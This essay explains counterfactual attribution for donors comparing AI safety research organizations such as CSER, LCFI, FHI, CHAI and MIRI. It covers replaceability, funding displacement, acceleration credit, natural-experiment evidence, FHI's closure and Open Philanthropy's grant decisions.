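# Counterfactual attribution when comparing AI safety research organizations

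## The organizations compared and the question asked about them

Counterfactual attribution means judging an organization by what would have been different had it never existed, and working out how much of a shared success is due to it. In AI safety (the research and policy work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction), donors need these judgements most.

Suppose a donor can afford one gift and is choosing between two organizations. One is a technical group, which mainly produces research on making AI systems safe. The other is a broad-mandate centre, an academic centre that covers AI safety along with other risks, ethics or policy. Ordinary donors face this choice. The University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, one such centre, lets anyone donate by card or direct debit on its giving page.

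The donor can learn roughly what each organization did with its money from its papers and accounts. It is much harder to find out what would have happened anyway. The technical group's researchers might have written the same papers in a computer science department or a company's safety team, and the officials the centre advised might have heard the same advice from somebody else.

### Five organizations

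**The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)** is a Cambridge research centre set up in 2012 by Martin Rees, then the Astronomer Royal, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It studies existential risks, which threaten the whole human species, and its *About us* page lists biological and environmental risks alongside AI. According to CSER, Tallinn gave the seed money and two further sponsors later joined him. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes's *Fundraising Success* lists the centre's backers for 2019 to 2024 as the Isaac Newton Trust, which gave a five-year grant, and nine others, including the Templeton World Charity Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The centre is still active in 2026 and is recruiting staff for a new master's course in global risk, as advertised in the University of Cambridge's *Unestablished Teaching Associate (Fixed Term)*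 (2026).

**The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (LCFI)**, also at Cambridge, works only on AI but covers nearly every aspect of it, with staff from machine learning, philosophy, history, literary studies and design. It opened in October 2016 on a ten-year core grant of £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, according to Price's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*. Counted from the opening, the ten years end in October 2026, so the grant is now at the end of its term. Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity has housed both LCFI and CSER since 2023. Its staff list, *People*, lists Rachel Adams as executive director of LCFI, Stephen Cave as academic director of LCFI and Sonja Amadae as director of CSER.

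**The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI)** was the Oxford forerunner of both. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 to work on large questions about humanity's prospects. In practice, its work covered AI safety and governance, biological risk and much philosophy. Open Philanthropy was its largest funder in its later years. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

**The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI)** is a technical group at the University of California, Berkeley. The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded it in 2016, with Open Philanthropy as the main initial funder. Much of its research concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want from how they behave.

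**The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)** is the oldest of the five and the only one outside a university. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two donors started it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For most of its history, it worked on the mathematics of how a very capable AI system could reliably pursue the goals its makers intended. Individual donors have supplied much of its money, and Open Philanthropy made several large grants in the late 2010s. MIRI moved its main effort to policy and public communication in 2024, so the label "technical group" fits it less well in 2026 than it did at the time of the older comparisons.

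### Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy, the funder behind several of those grants, changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014 and has been an independent organization since June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Coefficient Giving (2025) reports that it has helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion.

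Coefficient Giving changed its name partly because it was working less exclusively for Good Ventures. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) describes its employees as having been "outsourced staff for Good Ventures" for most of its history. Other donors accounted for about 15% of the money it raised or directed in 2024, according to its chief executive (Berger (2025), *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*), and its internal programs have since become funds that outside donors can join. Grants and write-ups from before the change carry the old name.

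### Counterfactual impact

The quantity that a donor would like to know has a simple definition. An organization's counterfactual impact is the value of the world with it minus the value of the world as it would have been without it:

V(world with the organization) − V(world without it)

V is the value of a whole course of events by the evaluator's own standard. The world with the organization is the actual one, and the world without it is the baseline, which is the evaluator's description of what would have happened otherwise. Since nobody knows how either world will turn out, both values are in practice expected values, averages over possible futures weighted by probability. The difference can be negative, for instance if an organization draws able people away from better work.

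Most of the trouble hides in the two things that the formula takes for granted, the standard of value and the baseline.

The choice of a standard of value matters much more for CSER than for CHAI, where nearly all the output bears on AI. CSER counts among its achievements workshops at the Vatican on sustainability and climate change, which it says fed into the papal encyclical on climate. A donor who cares about every threat to civilization will put some value on that, while a donor who cares only about AI will put none. The two could agree on every fact about CSER's history and still reach very different figures for its counterfactual impact.

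The baseline is harder, because the people and money behind an organization would still exist without it. Without CSER, Rees would still have been warning about the century's dangers, and Tallinn would still have been wealthy and worried about AI. The evaluator also has to pick a date for the removal. CSER's founders announced their aims in 2012, but its first postdoctoral researchers started only in September 2015, so "no CSER" might mean no founding initiative or just no research staff.

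If one organization had never existed, others might not have existed either. CSER takes credit for launching LCFI. The Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) presented LCFI as a collaboration among four universities that involved FHI, and CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* named Russell, who founded CHAI the following year, as a collaborator. An evaluator estimating what would have happened without CSER must decide whether LCFI would also not exist, whether Oxford would have hosted it, or whether the Leverhulme Trust would have spent £10 million on another subject. Each answer gives a different counterfactual impact for CSER. If LCFI needed both CSER and FHI, its whole value belongs in the counterfactual impact of each, and adding the two figures would count LCFI twice.

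### Existence, the next grant and credit

People who ask whether an organization "made a difference" may be asking any of three questions, and the answers can conflict.

The formula above shows whether the organization's *existence* mattered. It covers everything since the founding, and is most useful to someone writing the history of the field or considering founding a similar centre elsewhere.

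Whether the *next grant* matters is a narrower affair. The organization exists in both worlds, and the only difference between them is the grant:

V(world with the organization and the grant) − V(world with the organization but not the grant)

This is marginal impact, which is what the donor described at the start needs to know. A gift made in 2026 cannot help fund a conference held in 2015, so past achievements matter here only as evidence about what the staff are likely to do next.

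An example with invented numbers shows how much the two can differ. An established centre has made a difference of 100 units of value over its life. It asks a donor to fund one more researcher, whose work would be worth 2 units, but there is an 80% chance that another funder will pay for the post if the donor declines. The gift changes whether the post exists in only 20% of cases, so its marginal impact is 0.2 × 2, or 0.4 units. A young technical group has made a difference of only 5 units so far. It also wants a researcher whose work would be worth 2 units, but nobody else will pay, so the gift's marginal impact is the full 2 units. The donor's money therefore does five times as much good at the group, even though the centre has made twenty times as much difference over its life.

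The 0.4 is somewhat too low, because if the other funder doesn't have to pay for the post, it can spend the money on something else. But the ranking stands unless that alternative is nearly as good as the post.

The difference between the value of a centre's existence and the value of its next grant is sometimes smaller. When a centre's core funding runs out, a single large grant may decide whether the centre continues, and the marginal impact of that grant is then close to the value of all the centre's future work. LCFI may or may not be near that position in 2026, depending on how many of its posts the university and other grants now cover.

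At a centre with a broad mandate, it also matters which post the money would pay for. The University of Cambridge's *Research Associate (Fixed Term)* (2026) advertises a job at CSER in environmental risk, with funding from the Grantham Foundation for the Protection of the Environment until September 2028. A donor who wants more AI safety research learns almost nothing from this post's funding, and needs to know whether CSER has AI work that will not happen without the gift.

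*Credit* is a separate question, about how much of a fixed outcome to assign to each of the parties that contributed to it. The origin of AI safety as a field is an example. CSER says that it helped establish the field, and points to the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico that it helped organize and the open letter that followed. Coefficient Giving says that, beginning in the same year, it "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security". Both statements can be true, since a field can have several founders, but the two organizations cannot each receive all of the credit.

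Cambridge's descriptions of its two centres raise the same difficulty within one university. According to the University of Cambridge's *Existential risk*, CSER's work has led governments, policymakers and AI businesses around the world to pay more attention to existential risk and to take measures against it. According to the University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence governance, ethics and foresight*, LCFI's research and lobbying have led governments, policymakers and AI businesses around the world to introduce measures to improve AI governance. Some of those measures are presumably the same, so an evaluator who took both statements at face value and added them up would count some government decisions twice. The evaluator would also still need to ask what the governments would have done unprompted.

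Credit can also be entirely separate from counterfactual impact. For example, two centres might brief the same minister, who then acts but would have done so after either briefing alone. Each centre has a counterfactual impact of zero, because the minister would have acted without it, yet it would be odd to conclude that the briefings deserve no credit. Open Philanthropy's public grants database generally left out grants that it had advised other donors to make, partly to avoid taking what Berger called "undue credit" for their work.

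The three are easily confused because organizations report their successes when raising money, and readers naturally take those successes as proof that the organization's existence mattered. But past successes bear on credit, while fundraising concerns the next grant. Sometimes all three do go together, but a donor who assumes so will tend to give too much to organizations with famous past successes.

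### Why no experiment can settle it

In some areas of philanthropy, experiments provide most of the evidence about what would have happened otherwise. According to Berger, GiveWell's review of a recent meta-analysis found that chlorinating water cuts deaths among children under five by 12%. A figure like that comes from trials that compared many people who got chlorinated water with many similar people who did not. The second group provides the baseline, so nobody has to imagine one.

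A single centre has no such second set, because we can observe only the history in which CSER exists. The same problem applies to each child in a water trial, who cannot both drink the treated water and go without it. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A trial gets around it by estimating the average effect over a large group instead of the effect on each child. A funder of water treatment wants that average, but an average doesn't help somebody who wants to know about CSER in particular.

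A funder could randomize grants that are small and numerous. For example, it could draw lots among equally promising applicants for research fellowships and compare the winners' careers with the losers' some years later. This would be worth doing, and would provide some evidence about the marginal impact of a typical fellowship. But the funder couldn't use this method to measure the impact of a university centre that has already existed for fourteen years.

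Comparing Cambridge with universities that never had such a centre does not work well either. CSER arose at Cambridge because Rees and Price were already there and Tallinn was willing to fund it. Universities without a centre usually lacked people like that too, so the comparison would credit the centre with whatever its founders would have done without one. CSER also influences other universities through its workshops, papers and former staff. The five organizations here are too entangled for any of them to serve as a clean control for another. Even the closure of FHI does not provide a control, because no one can observe what would have happened at Oxford had the institute stayed open.

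The last obstacle is that the outcome is hard to measure. A funder without a control group can sometimes still see a measurable change. Coefficient Giving cites a 2019 study that found lead in Bangladeshi turmeric; after the food safety authority acted, blood lead levels fell by roughly 30%. Few steps separated the study from the blood tests, and lead was measured in both the turmeric and the blood. For CSER or MIRI, the equivalent outcome would be a change in the probability of a catastrophe that has not happened, which no instrument can measure. Coefficient Giving acknowledges the same difficulty with the risk of a global catastrophe from bioterrorism, where it finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis of individual grants "less illuminating" and relies more on intermediate goals and qualitative comparison. Even a funder who could compare the world in 2026 with and without CSER might find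 no catastrophe in either case and still not know how much safer one was than the other.

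## Estimating what would have happened without a centre

No experiment shows what would have happened without a particular centre, so an evaluator has to estimate it by considering each part separately. If the centre had never existed, its staff would have taken other jobs, its money would have gone to other uses, and other people would have found some of its ideas. Someone else might or might not have organized its meetings.

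FHI is the easiest of the five organizations to use as an example, because it has closed and one of its first researchers has written its history. Sandberg (2024) admits in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. It is better evidence for dates and sums of money than for how much FHI mattered.

### Staff, money, ideas and meetings

A researcher whom the centre never hired would still have worked somewhere, and the evaluator has to guess where and how well. The best evidence is the later careers of people who turned down the centre's job offers or came second in its hiring rounds, since they are roughly comparable to the researchers it hired. The centre usually knows who they are. The careers of people who left the centre are easier to find but less informative. FHI gave most researchers contracts of two or three years, and Sandberg guesses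 that it offered extensions to only about 30% of them. An evaluator could therefore follow plenty of former staff, but many are people whom FHI chose not to keep.

The researcher's other job has a baseline too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she would have produced 5 units of value a year at another safety group, which instead hired someone who produces 4. Without the centre, the group would have gained only 1 unit a year by hiring her, and the person she displaced would have had to find another job, which might or might not have been useful.

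A centre can also change what its staff are capable of. FHI often found that applicants were too focused on narrow topics, so in 2018 it started a Research Scholars Programme, which let promising young researchers spend two years at the institute learning to work across fields. Without FHI, some of them would have stayed specialists, which a list of their other job offers would not show.

Money is easier to trace than people, since large donors leave a record of their other gifts. But donors differ in what they would have funded instead. Between 2005 and 2016, according to Sandberg, 60% of FHI's funding came from the Oxford Martin School, 20% from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20% from private donors. The School funded Oxford research on the large problems of the century, so its money would probably have gone to another Oxford institute. Amlin wanted to know whether insurers were creating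 a shared risk by relying on the same few catastrophe models, and it is unlikely to have spent the money on existential risk otherwise. Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. It was already looking for ways to reduce risks from AI, and its next choice might have been nearly as good. For someone worried about AI, funding displacement was therefore probably higher for a pound from Open Philanthropy than for a pound from Amlin.

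The size of a grant can be a misleading guide to how much other work it displaced. FHI never spent a large part of the 2018 grant, because the Faculty of Philosophy had little capacity to hire and then froze hiring. How much other work the unspent part displaced depends on how long it was unavailable for other uses.

An evaluator can estimate which ideas would have appeared without a centre by looking at what the same people had done before it opened and what others were doing at the time. Sandberg traces FHI's work on existential risk back to a paper that Bostrom published in 2002, three years before FHI existed, so the paper would have existed without it. It is harder to judge whether the same is true of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 bestseller about the dangers of very capable AI. The book began as one chapter of a book on existential risk that he started in 2009, and an FHI study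 group discussed the drafts.

Bostrom might have written *Superintelligence* in an ordinary philosophy post, but FHI's early years suggest it would have taken him longer. The institute then had very little unrestricted money and only three salaried researchers besides its director. Its staff felt they had to write papers that other academics would recognize, sometimes on less relevant topics, to pay the bills. An ordinary department would presumably have put at least as much pressure on Bostrom to write such papers.

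Some of FHI's academic papers formalized discussions that the young AI safety community was already having, according to Sandberg. These included papers on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, including a harmful one. Without FHI the thesis would still have existed, perhaps only in blog posts, and academics might have taken longer to consider it.

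We can say least about FHI's role as a convener. FHI held a conference on global catastrophic risks in 2008 and another on AI in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind spoke. According to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, an early FHI workshop brought together thinkers who had previously worked apart, including MIRI's Yudkowsky. If another organizer would have held a similar meeting a year later, FHI made it happen a year sooner. But often many people want a meeting and none of them wants to organize it, in which case no similar meeting would have taken place without FHI. The evaluator can ask participants whom they met and what came of it, though they will mostly remember the meetings that produced results.

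The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, organized the Puerto Rico conference in 2015 and a second one at Asilomar in 2017. So another organization could act as convener by 2015, but this is weak evidence about 2008, when far fewer people were interested.

### Counting each pound and each person once

After estimating the parts, the evaluator has to combine them, and can easily subtract the same thing twice. In an invented example that leaves out staff for now, a centre's work is worth 100 units. Without the centre, other groups would have done 40 units of that work, 15 with their own money and 25 only because the centre's main donor would have given them the grant instead. The donor would also have funded something unrelated worth 5 units.

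Replaceability covers only what others would have done with their own money, so it is 15% here. Funding displacement is everything that the centre's money would have done elsewhere, which is 25 + 5, or 30 units. The centre's counterfactual impact is therefore

100 − 15 − 30 = 55 units.

A careless evaluator might subtract both the 40 units of work that others would have done and the 30 units that the money would have produced elsewhere, leaving the centre with 100 − 40 − 30 = 30 units. But the 25 units that others would have done only with the donor's grant are included in both figures, so they are subtracted twice. Subtracting them once gives 55 units.

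The same double counting can happen with staff. Suppose that without the centre, a researcher would have moved to another group, drawn her salary from the redirected grant and written the same paper. An evaluator could count that one paper three times, under her next job, under the donor's next grant and under what others would have discovered. The safest method is to keep a ledger. The evaluator lists every person and every pound in the actual world, decides where each would have been in the baseline, and values the resulting work only once.

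A ledger also helps evaluators avoid underestimating the centre's impact. To produce their 15 units, researchers in the other groups would have had to put aside other work. The centre's existence allows that work to happen, so if it is worth 9 units, the centre's counterfactual impact rises from 55 to 64. Evaluators who ask only whether someone else would have done the centre's work tend to overlook this.

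### Acceleration

Most research results would have been found eventually. If a centre only brings a result forward, it deserves credit for the time gained, not for all of the result's effects.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a result is worth 10 units a year and stays useful until a fixed date 30 years from now, when something better replaces it. The centre finds it today, so the world gets 10 × 30, or 300 units. Without the centre, another group, perhaps at an AI company, finds it two years later, and the world gets 10 × 28, or 280 units. The centre's credit is the difference:

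300 − 280 = 10 × 2 = 20 units.

The 300 units are the value of having the result at all. A centre that claims all of them assumes that nobody else would have found the result in the next 30 years.

Sometimes that assumption deserves a little weight. Suppose there is a 90% chance of a two-year delay and a 10% chance that nobody else would have found the result in time to use it. The expected credit is then 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 300 = 48 units, more than half of which comes from the unlikely case. Two evaluators could agree that a two-year delay is the most likely outcome and still differ by a factor of two because only one of them allows for the other 10%.

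The model fails when a result is useful only before a deadline. For example, a method for detecting deception in AI systems might be worth 300 units if engineers have it when a certain powerful system goes into use, and nothing if they get it later. If the centre discovers the method two years before another group would have, its head start is worth 300 units if the system goes into use during those two years, and nothing if it goes into use afterward, because the other group would have been in time anyway. The expected credit is 300 units times the probability that the deadline falls within those two years, or 30 units if the probability is 10%. Someone who expects dangerous systems soon might put the probability much higher, and so give much more credit for the same two years.

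Acceleration is also the wrong model when early work decides what later researchers do, because without the centre the field would have taken a different course, rather than the same course two years later. FHI launched a programme on the governance of AI in 2017 and published a research agenda for the subject. According to Sandberg, this gave the field its name and its plan. If an economics department had written the first agenda, later researchers might have spent their careers on different questions.

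Influence over a field's direction can do harm as well as good. Much early research on AI safety pictured the dangerous system as an agent pursuing its own goals. Eric Drexler, also at FHI, argued in 2019 that people could get many of the benefits of very advanced AI from systems that are not such agents. If he was right and the earlier picture led researchers away from more useful work, then introducing that picture sooner did harm. Acceleration credit can't be negative for a useful result, so an evaluator who relies on it alone will miss this possibility.

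### When leading scientists die

Economists have used the early deaths of leading scientists to test whether prominent researchers keep their field working in the directions they favour. Such a death affects one field but not similar ones, and its cause usually has nothing to do with how the research is going, so the unaffected fields can serve as a baseline.

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Wang and Graff Zivin, 2010) studied 112 academic "superstars" who died prematurely and unexpectedly. Their collaborators' quality-adjusted publication rates fell by 5% to 8% on average, and the decline lasted. According to an MIT News report on an earlier draft, the decline began only several years after the death and projects already under way did not suffer, so it was not just the disruption of losing a co-author partway through a project. The losses also depended more on how close the collaborators'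 subjects were to the superstar's than on whether they worked nearby or were friends. The collaborators seem to have lost a source of ideas. If centres help outside collaborators in the same way, counting only a centre's own papers misses part of the research that would be lost without it.

The 2010 study followed only people who had worked with the dead scientist. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) also covered everyone else in the field. The researchers took 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. For each, they used the software behind PubMed, a public index of biomedical papers, to find papers close in content to the scientist's recent work, and treated each cluster as a subfield. They then compared the 3,076 subfields that had lost an eminent scientist with 31,142 similar subfields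 whose eminent scientists were still alive. The two sets had followed similar paths before the deaths, which makes it more believable that the deaths caused them to diverge afterwards.

Relative to the comparison subfields, papers by the stars' former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the rise outweighed the fall and total output increased by about 5%, although the estimate is imprecise enough that the true change could be zero.

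The newcomers did unusually good work, judged by citations. The number of papers by non-collaborators that ended up among the most cited 1% rose by roughly 38%, while the number of little-cited papers hardly changed. The growth came mostly from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on more recent research and on ideas from elsewhere.

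Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. The stars do not seem to have kept them out on purpose. Only three of the 452 stars had sat on grant panels of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in the five years before they died, and another three had edited journals. The influx of outsiders was greatest where the star had been most eminent. It also appears to have been weaker where the star's collaborators formed a close circle or held much of the funding, but this is less certain.

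An evaluator estimating replaceability would normally ask the people closest to the centre who else could have done its work. That method would have badly misled an evaluator in these subfields, because the people closest to the star produced less after the death and hardly anyone would have thought to name the people who replaced the star.

However, these figures leave out the star's own papers, both before and after the death, so they measure how others responded, not whether the subfield made up for everything it lost. Azoulay and colleagues also found that the newcomers' total output had not risen, so science as a whole did not produce more. The newcomers had moved from other subfields and dropped the work they would have done there. This is the same kind of loss as the 9 units in the ledger above, and here it seems to have been large.

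### Researchers who narrowly missed a grant

A refused grant takes away the money but leaves the researcher in place, the reverse of a death. A well-known study of NIH grants gives some idea of what happens in that case. The NIH scores applications and mostly funds the best-scoring ones until the money runs out. Applicants just on either side of the cut-off are nearly equal in merit, so the results of those who narrowly failed can be used to estimate what those who narrowly succeeded would have done without the grant.

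*The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) uses all applications for the standard NIH research grant from 1980 to 2000. A grant of about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years. That is a 7% increase, so a typical applicant near the cut-off would have published around fourteen papers without the grant. Jacob and Lefgren suggest that the market for research funding is competitive, which would mean that researchers the NIH turns down can often get money elsewhere.

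The study measures what a grant did for the person who received it, so its figure of $1.7 million per extra paper doesn't tell us how much research the money buys overall. If a refused applicant gets a foundation grant instead, the foundation has less for other applicants, and the comparison doesn't count the work they fail to do. Measuring the overall effect requires looking at whole research areas. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues used quirks in the NIH's review rules that happened to send more money to some areas than to others, and found that the extra money led to more patents by drug and biotechnology companies. The sizes of the two effects aren't comparable, because one is measured in papers and the other in patents, but it makes sense that funding would have a clearer effect on a whole area than on one scientist, who can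 find another funder far more easily.

Cut-offs also may not work well as a stand-in for chance. NIH staff have some discretion over which applications to fund, so they may choose an applicant just below the line over one just above it for reasons related to the applicants' promise. *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, which examines NIH fellowships for young researchers, argues that such discretion makes the cut-off method unsuitable for many science-funding schemes. Even where the method is suitable, it shows only what happened to borderline applicants. The strongest applicants might have found other money more easily, or might have made better use of the grant.

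### From the life sciences to a small, young field

American medical schools and academic medical centres had over 200,000 faculty members in 2015. Many of them could move into a neighbouring subfield while keeping their job, salary and laboratory. When FHI opened in 2005, the study of existential risk had no comparable pool of researchers. An 8.6% rise in papers by outsiders requires outsiders with the right skills, and very few such people had even heard of the subject then.

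Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to other fields, for two reasons. They found that eminent scientists discourage new people and new ideas, but they suggest that this may be useful while a field is starting up, because it gives researchers shared assumptions and methods to build on. They also suggest that the chance to shape a new field may encourage people to take the risk of founding one. If the first suggestion is right, FHI's hold over the early discussion of AI risk might have helped the field, even if the same hold would have hindered it in 2020.

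Funding also differs, since three of the five organizations compared here have depended heavily on Open Philanthropy at some point. If Open Philanthropy had turned down CHAI in 2016, Russell would presumably have had fewer other funders to approach than a biologist whom the NIH had refused. The NIH study would then understate the harm of losing a grant like CHAI's.

More basically, the evaluator is imagining a different loss from the one either kind of study measures. When a scientist dies, the laboratory, the university and the grant system remain, whereas if CSER had never existed, the people would still be alive but without the institution that paid them and gave them a reason to talk to each other. The medical evidence doesn't directly address this convening role. Papers and citations are also a poor measure for a centre that spends much of its time advising officials.

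I would not borrow any of the percentages. The directions of the effects seem safer to use: when a leader disappears, other people respond, some of them are people nobody expected, and they give something up to do it. How strongly they respond should depend on the date. Sandberg describes AI governance as growing, within a few years, from a small team based mainly at FHI into a network of institutes around the world. A baseline for a centre's work in 2005 or 2012 should therefore include fewer replacements and longer delays than the medical studies suggest. Those studies are a somewhat better guide for work in 2026.

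### The closure of FHI

AI safety has had one conspicuous closure, that of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). In the years before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff and was more active than ever. In 2020, the Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from hiring and raising money. According to Sandberg, the lead researchers gradually left, as did most of a promising group of junior researchers. In late 2023 the Faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed in April 2024. 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down* quotes the closing statement, in which FHI blames "administrative headwinds" in the Faculty. That is FHI's side of the story, although Sandberg concedes that the institute put too little effort into its relations with the university.

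Allan Dafoe's governance team, by then the largest in the institute, left as a group and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI in 2021 to escape the Faculty's restrictions. Other staff helped build what Sandberg calls an ecosystem of new non-profits. Bostrom, the director throughout, was leaving Oxford, according to *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)* (2024), a blog post from the week of the closure.

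Most of the research lines had also found other homes, or had ended, well before 2024:

| Research line | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Ethics of human enhancement | Wound down from about 2010; some members carried on, partly with Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics |
| Automation and jobs | Continued in a separate Oxford Martin School programme |
| Shared risk in insurance models | Passed to a collaboration with Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking |
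| AI governance | Left with the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2021 |
| Copying brains into software | Continues among outside researchers, whom FHI met at a joint workshop in 2023 |
| Limits of what a future civilization could achieve | Awaits publication in a book by Sandberg |

FHI's closure looks at first like a good natural experiment. FHI was not running out of ideas or donors when the freeze began, so the closure had little to do with how much the field needed the institute. In that respect, it resembles the death of a scientist in mid-career.

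But the closure was very slow. Azoulay and colleagues distinguish sudden deaths from expected ones because a scientist who knows that death is coming can arrange the succession. FHI had four years to do this, and its largest team had been independent for three years by the time the institute closed. Comparing the field just before April 2024 with the field just after would show almost nothing, because so few people were left at FHI. A comparison starting in 2020 would include the pandemic and the huge growth of interest in AI that followed ChatGPT, which would hide the effect of losing one institute. Azoulay and colleagues could average out unrelated events like these across 452 deaths, which is impossible with a single closure.

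Even a sudden closure would not reveal what would have happened had FHI never opened. By 2024, FHI had published its papers and trained its researchers, and *Superintelligence* had been on sale for ten years. CSER also existed, and Sandberg writes that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then FHI's administrator, was instrumental in starting it in 2012 and became its founding executive director. Closing FHI took none of this away, but some or all of it would be missing from a baseline in which FHI never opened.

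The survival of FHI's research lines is ambiguous for the same reason. If work on AI governance continues to thrive without FHI, perhaps FHI was replaceable from the start. Or perhaps it did the early work so well that nobody needed it by 2021. The institute was aiming for this second outcome when it tried to pick up neglected topics, show that progress was possible and then hand them on. The field would look much the same today in both cases, but FHI's counterfactual impact would be small in the first and large in the second.

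More careful study of the closure could show how much FHI would have added after 2020 had the Faculty let it grow. Sandberg believes that it could have achieved far more. One test would be to see whether anyone takes up the topics that only FHI was working on. A poor result for those last years would be weak evidence about the first fifteen. Azoulay and colleagues recognize the same limit in their study of star scientists, who died at a median age of 61. Some of their fields did better afterwards, particularly those where the star's own line of work had been losing momentum. But the effects of the deaths reflect only what those scientists were contributing near the end, and most of them had become stars for much earlier work.

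## How Open Philanthropy and other funders judge the difference a grant makes

A funder has to decide before the work exists, so it must guess what will happen with the grant as well as what would happen without it, whereas anyone who studies FHI can see what it did. Muehlhauser wrote in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* (2016) that Open Philanthropy's grants depended on "uncertain, subjective judgments", including some about what would happen without a particular grant.

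### From proposal to decision

At Open Philanthropy, a staff member, the grant investigator, looked into a possible grant and wrote an internal case for it, including reservations about it. In 2016, the recommendation needed approval from Cari Tuna and executive director Holden Karnofsky, according to Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*. Senior leaders still formally approve grants but often defer to the staff who know the subject best, according to Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* (November 2025).

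Other funders trust procedures more than individuals. Coefficient Giving calls this a process-based approach. Several reviewers might rate each proposal on fixed criteria, and a formula set in advance combines the ratings. The NIH often works this way. Fixed criteria would let outsiders check whether a funder had asked every applicant the same questions about the baseline, though they wouldn't measure counterfactual impact. Without fixed criteria, outsiders depend on what the funder chooses to publish about each grant.

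Open Philanthropy warned in 2016 that it did not expect to fully justify its decisions in writing. Investigators wrote for the decision-makers, and other staff later turned the internal case into a public page, so that investigators would not avoid good grants that were hard to explain. The pages on MIRI and CHAI are therefore summaries, and staff at both organizations reviewed them before publication. They are good evidence of what Open Philanthropy considered, but not of how much weight it gave each consideration.

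Coefficient Giving compares each proposal with a bar, the lowest expected return that justifies a grant. In principle, the bar equals the good the money would do in the next-best grant, so a proposal that clears it has already made up for its funding displacement. But the bar does not account for replaceability. A proposal can far exceed the bar and still be a poor use of money if another donor would have paid for it.

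### Hits-based giving

Open Philanthropy has long been willing to fund work that will probably fail. In a 2016 post, it said it would accept a more than 90% chance of failure if success would be valuable enough. It compared two $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and the other with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both prevent 500 deaths in expectation, so Open Philanthropy would consider them equally promising.

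They need different baselines, though. The risky grant has value only in the 10% of cases where the project succeeds, so the evaluator needs to know whether somebody else would have achieved the same success in those cases. If there is a 50% chance of that, the grant prevents 0.1 × 0.5 × 5,000 = 250 deaths in expectation. Perhaps nobody else would have funded most of the failures, but that adds nothing to the grant's value.

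Asking how likely other donors are to fund projects of this kind can therefore mislead an evaluator. The few projects that succeed may be the ones that would have attracted other donors once early results looked good, which would make the original funder's money most replaceable in the projects that matter most. A hits-based funder tries to avoid this by looking for ideas that others overlook, but Open Philanthropy saw a risk in that too, because other funders may have had good reasons to turn a project down.

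The historical examples don't establish what would have happened without the funder. Open Philanthropy cites a book that credits the philanthropist Katharine McCormick as the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. But someone else might have funded that research five years later, in which case she would deserve credit only for speeding it up.

Famous successes are also weak evidence of how often such bets succeed, and Open Philanthropy acknowledged that survivorship bias might affect its examples. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed a study of the success rate and offered $1,500 to have it done. A funder would need many grants to check its own record. If it makes 20 independent grants that each have a 10% chance of success, there is a 12% chance that all fail. If each has only a 5% chance, there is still a 64% chance that at least one succeeds, which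 the funder might take as proof of good judgement.

In its 2025 account, Coefficient Giving is a little more cautious. It suspects its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and accepts this as a practical reason to prefer safer grants in some cases. It also lists disappointments, such as advocacy for pandemic preparedness that led to little of the proposed government funding. Its three detailed examples of success concern protein design, housing and farm animals. The approach has been tested much less in AI safety, where nobody can yet say which grants were hits.

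### The 2016 grant to MIRI

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, after deciding against $1.5 million a year for two years. Its write-up makes it fairly clear that MIRI would have continued at about its existing size without the grant, so the money would pay for growth. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI expected $1.6 million to $2 million from other sources that year, roughly enough to cover its expenses of $1.8 million to $2 million, and had at least $2.4 million in reserve. MIRI (2016) said that the grant, together with a recent gift of $300,000, would help it double its research team again.

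The grant's impact therefore depended on how useful the additional researchers would be. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for recent work and preferred papers by newer staff, partly to see what one more new hire might contribute. This was sensible evidence about marginal impact, but it would have been poor evidence about the impact of MIRI's existence because it left out most of what MIRI had done since 2000.

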